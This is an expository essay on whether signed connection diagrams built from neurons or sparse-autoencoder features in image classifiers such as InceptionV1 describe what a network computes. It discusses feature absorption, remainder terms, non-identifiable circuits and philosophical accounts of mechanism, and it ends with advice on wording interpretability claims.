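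### Finding directions with sparse autoencoders

The usual tool for finding suitable directions is a sparse autoencoder. Its units, called features, outnumber the layer's neurons and together approximate the activations:

activations ≈ constant + the sum, over all features i, of activation of feature i × direction i

Training minimises the squared error of this approximation plus a penalty on the total activation of the features. A larger penalty usually leaves fewer features active but makes the approximation worse. Computing an edge requires the direction in the formula for the earlier feature and the autoencoder's encoder weights for the later one, because the encoder weights determine how strongly a feature responds.

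Gorton trained such autoencoders on five early layers of InceptionV1. Some of the resulting features fill gaps between the known curve detectors, and others separate the meanings of single neurons. For example, neuron 376 of mixed3b responds to boundaries, most strongly to those with fur on one side. The autoencoder split it into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur. This could matter for the signs of relations, because fur might be evidence for an animal in a later layer while an ordinary boundary is not.

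Gorton tested the curve features on the same kind of synthetic curves that the original curve researchers used, which is better evidence than a set of striking photographs. The rest of the paper is mainly examples, and Gorton describes the paper as an early report that does not try to show systematically how common these improvements are.

The nodes depend on the autoencoder's settings. Neuron 359 of mixed3b, for example, responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into a left curve, a right curve and another double curve. Gorton suspected that the double-curve feature was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with larger penalties. As the penalty rose, the double-curve feature weakened and the two single-curve features grew stronger. A diagram based on these features would have different nodes and edges of different strength,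 even though the network's weights had not changed.

### New errors from the repair

An autoencoder can miss part of a concept if it is trained on only some of the neurons that represent it. In InceptionV1's mixed3b layer, Gorton had used only the neurons in one of the parallel branches, assuming that each feature would mostly stay within a branch. Later experiments on the whole layer showed that even the feature most concentrated in that branch had only about 80% of its positive weight there. Bozoukov also reports features spread over several layers, which an autoencoder trained on one layer cannot fully capture.

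A feature also does not always correspond to one concept. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats a concept as the set of inputs it applies to and examines how well features match it. One feature may cover both tigers and cars. Zhang, Lin and colleagues proved that a single ReLU feature can separate a concept from everything else only if a flat boundary can do so. Adding more features helps, but for some concepts no finite combination of ReLU features is enough.

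One test compared single features with combinations of features on ten classes of photographs, using features learned from the output of an image model called DINOv3. It scored each match with F1, which is 1 if a feature or combination is active on all the images of a class and no others. For tench, a kind of fish, the best single feature in one autoencoder scored 0.446, and requiring five features to be active together raised this to 0.768. But a combination has no single edge to the next layer. Each of the five features has its own weights, and we cannot read the logical AND that combines them from the weight matrix.

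A different type of autoencoder, Top-K, often avoids this need for combinations. It keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features and sets the rest to zero. Across these ten classes and five ratings of written reviews, 12 of the 15 concepts got their best score from a single Top-K feature. However, the features now compete, which is a disadvantage for our purpose. If a snout feature pushes a wheel feature out of the top group, the wheel feature is set to zero, although the original network may contain no inhibition between them. A signed diagram has to distinguish this competition from the network's own connections.

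A general feature can also fail to respond to inputs where a more specific feature responds instead. This is called feature absorption. In one language-model autoencoder, Zhang and colleagues found that the feature closest to "begins with s" missed 682 words or word fragments that begin with s, 306 of which were covered by a feature for the fragment "st". If a snout feature similarly failed to respond to pugs because a pug feature responded instead, its negative edge to "car" would not cover the pug in the parked car. Someone looking only at the snout feature might conclude that pugs do not inhibit the car neuron.

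Finally, the autoencoder's approximation leaves a remainder, and the remainder also passes through the network's weights:

pre-activation = bias + contribution of the constant + contributions of the features + contribution of the remainder

If the features add 1.0 to the car neuron's pre-activation and the remainder subtracts 0.7, a diagram of the features alone would leave out most of the inhibition. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, pointed out how large the remainder could be in language models. Replacing the original activations with the reconstruction from one of the best autoencoders of the time usually made a model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. A circuit needs autoencoders in several layers, which may make the predictions even worse. It therefore helps to draw the remainder as an unlabelled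 node in each layer, with its excitation and inhibition shown separately.

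## Whether a connection diagram describes the model's reasoning

An edge in a connection diagram may show that the snout neuron lowers the car neuron's pre-activation, which is a claim about arithmetic. Even if every edge is correct, it takes a further argument to conclude that "the network decides that this is not a car because it sees a snout", which sounds like a claim about thinking. Some researchers have explicitly drawn this kind of conclusion.

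Olah and colleagues write of InceptionV1 that "you can literally read meaningful algorithms off of the weights." Their wider theory is that networks consist of understandable features joined by understandable circuits. They present it as speculative and compare it to three claims that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, one of which turned out to be badly wrong. Townsend and colleagues argue that ERIC's rules "faithfully represent how the CNN 'thinks'", although they add that a machine need not think like a human. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, make the more general claim that neural networks contain implicit explanations and that researchers can extract them.

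The claim about weights is better supported, at least for a few circuits, because the network calculates with its weights. ERIC derives its rules only from which neurons are active together, so the rules need not match the steps the network computes.

### Three meanings of "reasoning"

"Reasoning" can simply mean a sequence of causes. For example, a wheel in the picture activates the wheel neuron, which excites the car neuron, which raises the score for "car". *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) treats explanations of computation as causal explanations. A good one identifies what makes a difference to the outcome, shows what would have happened otherwise, and gives some control over the system. A connection diagram can do all of this if ablations or edits to the weights have confirmed its edges.

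Reasoning in a stronger sense also requires the steps to track meanings. The wheel neuron must carry information about wheels, and the network must use it as information about wheels. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, explain this with a distinction from the philosophy of mind between a vehicle, which is whatever carries information inside the system, such as a neuron's activity, and its content, which is what the information is about. The edges of a diagram connect vehicles, so the labels, which name contents, need separate evidence.

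The most demanding sense is inference from reasons, as when someone believes that it will rain because of the black clouds. Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, apply a mathematical theory of reasons to neural networks. They treat each neuron as a reason for or against a proposition, such as "the image shows a 3". To find its strength, they give each image in a sample a weight of e^(the neuron's activation) and calculate how the odds of the proposition change:

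strength = ½ × ln(odds with the weights / odds without them)

Suppose half the images in a sample show cars and half show dogs, and the snout neuron has a value of 0 on the cars and 1 on the dogs. The odds of "car" fall from 1 to 1/e, or about 0.37, so the strength is −0.5 and the snout neuron counts against "car". The calculation does not use the connection from snout to car, so deleting that connection would leave the strength at −0.5. The measure therefore describes what an observer could infer from the neuron, which may differ from what the network does with it.

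Hornischer and Leitgeb tested whether the network uses these reasons. They trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, to recognise handwritten digits, then changed the activations of 20 neurons at a time in a late layer. For nine of the ten digits, when they altered the neurons that counted most strongly against the correct digit, the network always stopped choosing that digit. This is not very surprising, because a large change to 20 neurons might change any answer. In a more informative test, they used images of other digits and altered the 20 neurons that counted most strongly in favour of a chosen digit. For seven of the ten digits, the network then chose that digit about 60% of the time.

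These results show that the neurons influence the answer roughly as their strengths predict, but not that the network has reasons in the way a person does. Hornischer and Leitgeb start from a philosophical account in which having a reason is an attitude of an agent, who weighs the reason against others before forming a belief. The car neuron also adds up evidence for and against, but a device can do that without having attitudes. Whether a network has attitudes depends on one's theory of attitudes, and a diagram's signed edges can't settle that. A diagram can therefore support claims about causes, and with more work claims about meanings, but not claims about inference from reasons.

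### Edges that excite in one context and inhibit in another

The effect of one concept on another can change direction depending on a third, but a plus or minus sign suggests that the direction is always the same. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit with four inputs, A1 to A4, which are either on or off. A left gate is on if A1 and A2 match, a right gate is on if A3 and A4 match, and a final gate is on if the left and right gates match. Turning A1 on turns the left gate on if A2 is on but off if A2 is off, so neither sign would be right for the connection from A1 to the left gate. Geiger and colleagues still draw an arrow there, because in their diagrams an arrow means only that changing one variable can change the other in a suitable context.

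They also construct a ReLU network that implements the circuit. Two of its neurons compute ReLU(A1 − A2) and ReLU(A2 − A1), and the left gate is on when these two neurons have the same value. Every connection in this network has a definite sign. For example, A1 excites the first neuron and inhibits the second. The sign becomes ambiguous only when we merge the two neurons into a single node called "A1 and A2 match", much as opposite paths cancel in expanded weights.

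Between neurons in adjacent layers, the effect on the pre-activation has the same sign on every image, at least for a given position. The objection therefore applies only to edges that skip over neurons, edges between groups of neurons, and edges measured on outputs. For those, it is better to state the condition along with the sign, as in "A1 excites the left gate when A2 is on". Hesse and colleagues define inhibition conditionally in the same way.

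With the condition included, the statement is also easy to test, because the circuit has only 16 possible inputs and anyone can check them all. Olah and colleagues defend circuits in general on similar grounds, arguing that claims about the behaviour of a small enough circuit become a matter of mathematics. They acknowledge that such claims cover far less than the behaviour of the whole model. They hope that researchers can eventually break down claims about the model into claims about circuits, but nobody has done this for a network the size of InceptionV1.

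### Effects that need several concepts together

An edge connects two concepts, but some effects depend on three or more. Suppose a neuron receives a weight of +1 from each of wheel, window and headlight. With a bias of 0, any one of them turns the neuron on, so it computes something like OR. With a bias of −2, it turns on only if all three are present, so it computes AND. The diagram shows the same three excitatory edges of equal strength in both cases.

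Printing the bias next to each node would solve this problem, but it wouldn't help with the four-input circuit. Its final gate is on whenever an even number of inputs are on. If we fix any one, two or three of the inputs and try every setting of the rest, the final gate is on in exactly half the cases. A method that measures the average effect of inputs on the answer, whether singly, in pairs or in threes, would therefore find no effect. A diagram of direct links from inputs to answer, built from these measurements, would have no edges, even though the inputs determine the answer.

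Rules can express such combinations, but some combinations need many rules. "Car if wheel and window and headlight" is a single rule. The final gate needs eight rules with four conditions each, one for every combination with an even number of inputs on, and a similar gate with ten inputs would need 512. A method like ERIC, which limits the depth of its decision trees, would have to leave out most of these rules.

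How much this matters in practice depends on how often image classifiers combine concepts in this way. Olah and colleagues report circuits in InceptionV1 that compute AND, OR and XOR over visual features, but they give no figure for how common such combinations are.

A diagram of pairwise connections could in principle describe the network completely, because the network itself consists of pairwise weights, biases and nonlinearities. But a diagram that kept all of them would be as hard to understand as the network. Hesse and colleagues describe the aim of explanation as a simplified causal model that lets a person answer particular questions, and they argue that the right amount of simplification depends on the person and the task. A diagram of signed edges is a reasonable choice for asking whether a snout counts as evidence against a car, but a poor one for asking which set of parts is enough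 for the network to recognise a car.

### Labels that suggest the wrong meaning

ERIC first produces rules with codes for the neurons, such as "street if LW and not SG". A researcher then replaces LW with "crowd" and SG with "grass". This does not change which images the rule classifies as streets, so the rule's accuracy is not evidence that the words in the diagram are correct.

Some of the neurons' labels are doubtful. One rule classifies a scene as a desert road if there is grass but no trees, and one of the three "tree" neurons that must be inactive has only a placeholder label. Townsend and colleagues found nothing that its images clearly had in common, except perhaps an object in the centre, which was a car in two images, a lake in another and planks of wood in another. They suggest that the neuron may respond to a regularity that people have no word for. The rule looks like common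 sense when this neuron is labelled "other trees", but it would look very odd if the label were "something in the centre".

Philosophers have proposed a test for such cases. Williams and colleagues describe an argument by Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann about beliefs in language models. It isn't enough for an internal state to carry information. The system must also use the state, in a way that fits its supposed content. For the neuron labelled "crowd", this suggests an experiment with three parts:

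1. Paste people into photographs of empty desert roads and check that the neuron becomes more active. Paste in lamp posts and other upright objects as a control.
2. Check that the network's answer moves towards "street".
3. Repeat this while holding the neuron at its original value, and check that the answer moves less.

If lamp posts activate the neuron as strongly as people do, the neuron's label is wrong. If a crowd changes the network's answer just as much when the neuron's activation is held fixed, the neuron may detect crowds, but the network does not depend on it to treat a crowd as evidence for a street.

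An imperfect label can still help predict a network's mistakes. The rule about crowds and grass would misclassify a forest road with people on it and no visible grass as a street. Townsend and colleagues found a photograph like this, and the network also classified it as a street. Someone planning to use the network would want to know about this weakness, even if the neuron detects upright shapes instead of crowds.

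A partial connection diagram is much better for finding shortcuts than for ruling them out. A single confirmed edge is enough to show that a network relies on something it should ignore, such as the coloured patches next to skin lesions, but showing that it has no such shortcuts would require a diagram of every connection that matters.

### Many explanations for one network

All of this assumes that there is one correct diagram. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this assumption by counting how many explanations fit a single network. They call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that passes the tests researchers apply. The term comes from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data allow only one set of parameter values.

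Their main example was a network trained to compute XOR, with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It was small enough to search exhaustively, and they did so in two ways.

They first tested every possible part of the network on its own, with everything else deleted, and found 85 circuits that computed XOR without error. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to interpret every neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistently with the neurons before it. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

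They then started from the algorithm, taking two different ways to build XOR from simpler gates and searching for neurons that could act as those gates. They tested each match by interchanging activations, as in causal abstraction, and accepted only perfect scores. They found 159 ways to match an algorithm to the neurons, including some for each algorithm.

One neuron can have several interpretations. Suppose a neuron adds an input for wheel and an input for window, so its value is 0 when neither is present, 1 when one is and 2 when both are. If we count any value above 0.5 as "true", the neuron computes "wheel or window". If we count only values above 1.5, it computes "wheel and window". The neuron's weights are the same in both cases, and we can often adjust the rest of the explanation to fit either threshold.

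| Neurons in each hidden layer | Median number of circuit interpretations | Median number of matches for an algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

The table shows how the numbers grew when Méloux and colleagues repeated the experiment with other logic gates and larger networks. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match for an algorithm. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

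They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and searched its last few layers, which had three neurons each. These layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked. The earlier layers were too large to search, but if they contain even one working circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209.

The totals probably overstate the disagreement, because some of the 85 circuits may differ only in connections that don't affect the output. The circuits also only had to reproduce the network's answers, and further tests, such as predicting the effect of an edit to the weights, would eliminate some of them. Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one in their experiments. They acknowledge that very small networks may differ from large ones, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks should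 show why.

All of the roughly 45,500 interpretations describe the same network with the same weights, so the sign of the connection between two given neurons is the same in each. They differ in which connections they include in the circuit and what they take the neurons to stand for. This objection therefore applies to the claim "this is the circuit that recognises cars", but not to "the weight from this neuron to that one is −1.2".

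Geiger and colleagues show that even the order of the steps can depend on the description. In a second description of their four-input circuit, one variable computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. The left gate still has a value, but nothing depends on it. An exact mathematical translation turns this description into the original one, where the left gate is a necessary step. Which description is right depends on what we count as changing one variable while leaving the others alone. In a real network, changing one neuron at a time is an obvious choice, but the right choice is less obvious when each concept is spread over many neurons.

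### What philosophers of science mean by a mechanism

In a well-developed account from the philosophy of science, explaining how something works means describing its mechanism, the set of parts whose organised activities produce the behaviour, as the parts of a heart pump blood. The article *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* argues for studying neural networks this way, using discovery strategies from the life sciences.

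*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2024) argues that the work on curve detectors in InceptionV1 fits this account. The researchers divided the early layers into families of neurons (decomposition), worked out which neurons do which job (localisation), and rebuilt the circuit by hand from what they had learned (recomposition). Most connection diagrams stop after localisation, so they lack recomposition, the step that best shows whether the parts, as described, produce the behaviour.

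A strict version of the account requires an explanation with no gaps in the causal story. Rabiza concedes that descriptions of neural networks fail this requirement because they leave out the physical computer. He calls them "mechanism sketches", a philosophical term for explanations that deliberately omit some structural details. Leaving out the hardware is harmless because the same weights give essentially the same answers on any working computer. The gaps in a connection diagram are more serious. They include thousands of small weights and many neurons without a clear label, which researchers left out because they do not know what these parts do.

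Other philosophers doubt that networks have suitable parts at all. In *Does Mechanistic Interpretability Research Provide Mechanistic Explanations?*, Stein (2026) argues that neural networks are among the complex systems that resist decomposition, and that central examples of mechanistic interpretability research therefore do not give mechanistic explanations. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* raises a similar doubt on practical grounds, arguing that more than a decade of research has not shown that a detailed mechanistic account of a large model is achievable.

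The rebuilt curve detectors are hard to reconcile with a sweeping version of this view, because researchers identified their parts and put them back together. But curve detectors are simple neurons in an early layer, and their inputs form regular families. A late layer whose neurons each respond to several unrelated things fits Stein's description much better. Some parts of a network may therefore be decomposable while others are not, and success with curves is weak evidence that the same can be done for snouts and cars.

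Williams and colleagues question a different assumption, the "One True Decomposition", which holds that a network has a single correct breakdown into parts. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without asking which level is the real one, and a network may likewise have several useful descriptions. Williams and colleagues recommend judging a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. On this view, a diagram of neurons and a diagram of directions could both be right.

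This is a good answer when two diagrams differ in their level of detail, but it does not resolve the XOR result. Méloux and colleagues held the question and the kind of simplification fixed, so their explanations are competing accounts at the same level. They suggest that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation, which seems right for repairing a fault. But two diagrams with conflicting steps cannot both show the sequence of steps the network takes, so someone who wants to describe its reasoning has to choose between them.

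### How to word a claim

The wording of a claim should match the evidence for it. The table gives examples for the snout and the car. The figures for the image-based edge and the rule are invented.

| Evidence | Careful wording | Wording to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Weight between adjacent layers | "At this position, each unit of activity in the neuron labelled 'snout' lowers the pre-activation of the neuron labelled 'car' by 1.2." | "The network uses snouts to rule out cars." |
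| Ablation on images | "On 200 photographs of dogs in cars, setting the 'snout' neuron to zero raised the 'car' neuron's pre-activation by 0.9 on average." | "Snouts inhibit cars." |
| Extracted rule | "On 1,000 test images, the rule 'car if wheel and not snout' gave the same answer as the network 92% of the time." | "The network concludes that it is a car because there is no snout." |

A careful description of a weight-based edge makes no claim about photographs. If the edge skips a layer, the description should include a note that the number leaves out the nonlinearities in between, and should give the positive and negative paths separately.

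An edge measured on images needs a description of the images, the replacement value and the quantity measured. If the effect changes sign between images, "excites on 60% of the images and inhibits on 40%" is more informative than an average close to zero. An attribution without an ablation supports only a statement such as "contributed −1.2 according to this method". Researchers who pasted in a patch instead of changing a neuron can say that the patch lowered the activation, but not which connection was responsible.

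When a rule contains "not snout", it is safe to say that the rule "predicts" or "agrees with" the model's answer. Saying that snout "inhibits" the answer requires support from a weight or an experiment, and "because" is justified only after someone has changed the neuron and seen the answer change.

Names for neurons and circuits need similar care. "The neuron labelled 'snout'" is accurate once someone has chosen that label, but calling it "the snout detector" requires tests with pictures of snouts and of things that resemble them. "A circuit that is sufficient for this task on these images" is better than "the circuit", unless the researchers have looked for other circuits and found none.

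The word "reasoning" is acceptable if the report defines it as the causal steps from image to answer and presents interventions that test those steps. Without that definition, many readers will think the word means that the network weighs reasons as a person would. The phrase "part of the computation that leads to the answer" avoids this misunderstanding.
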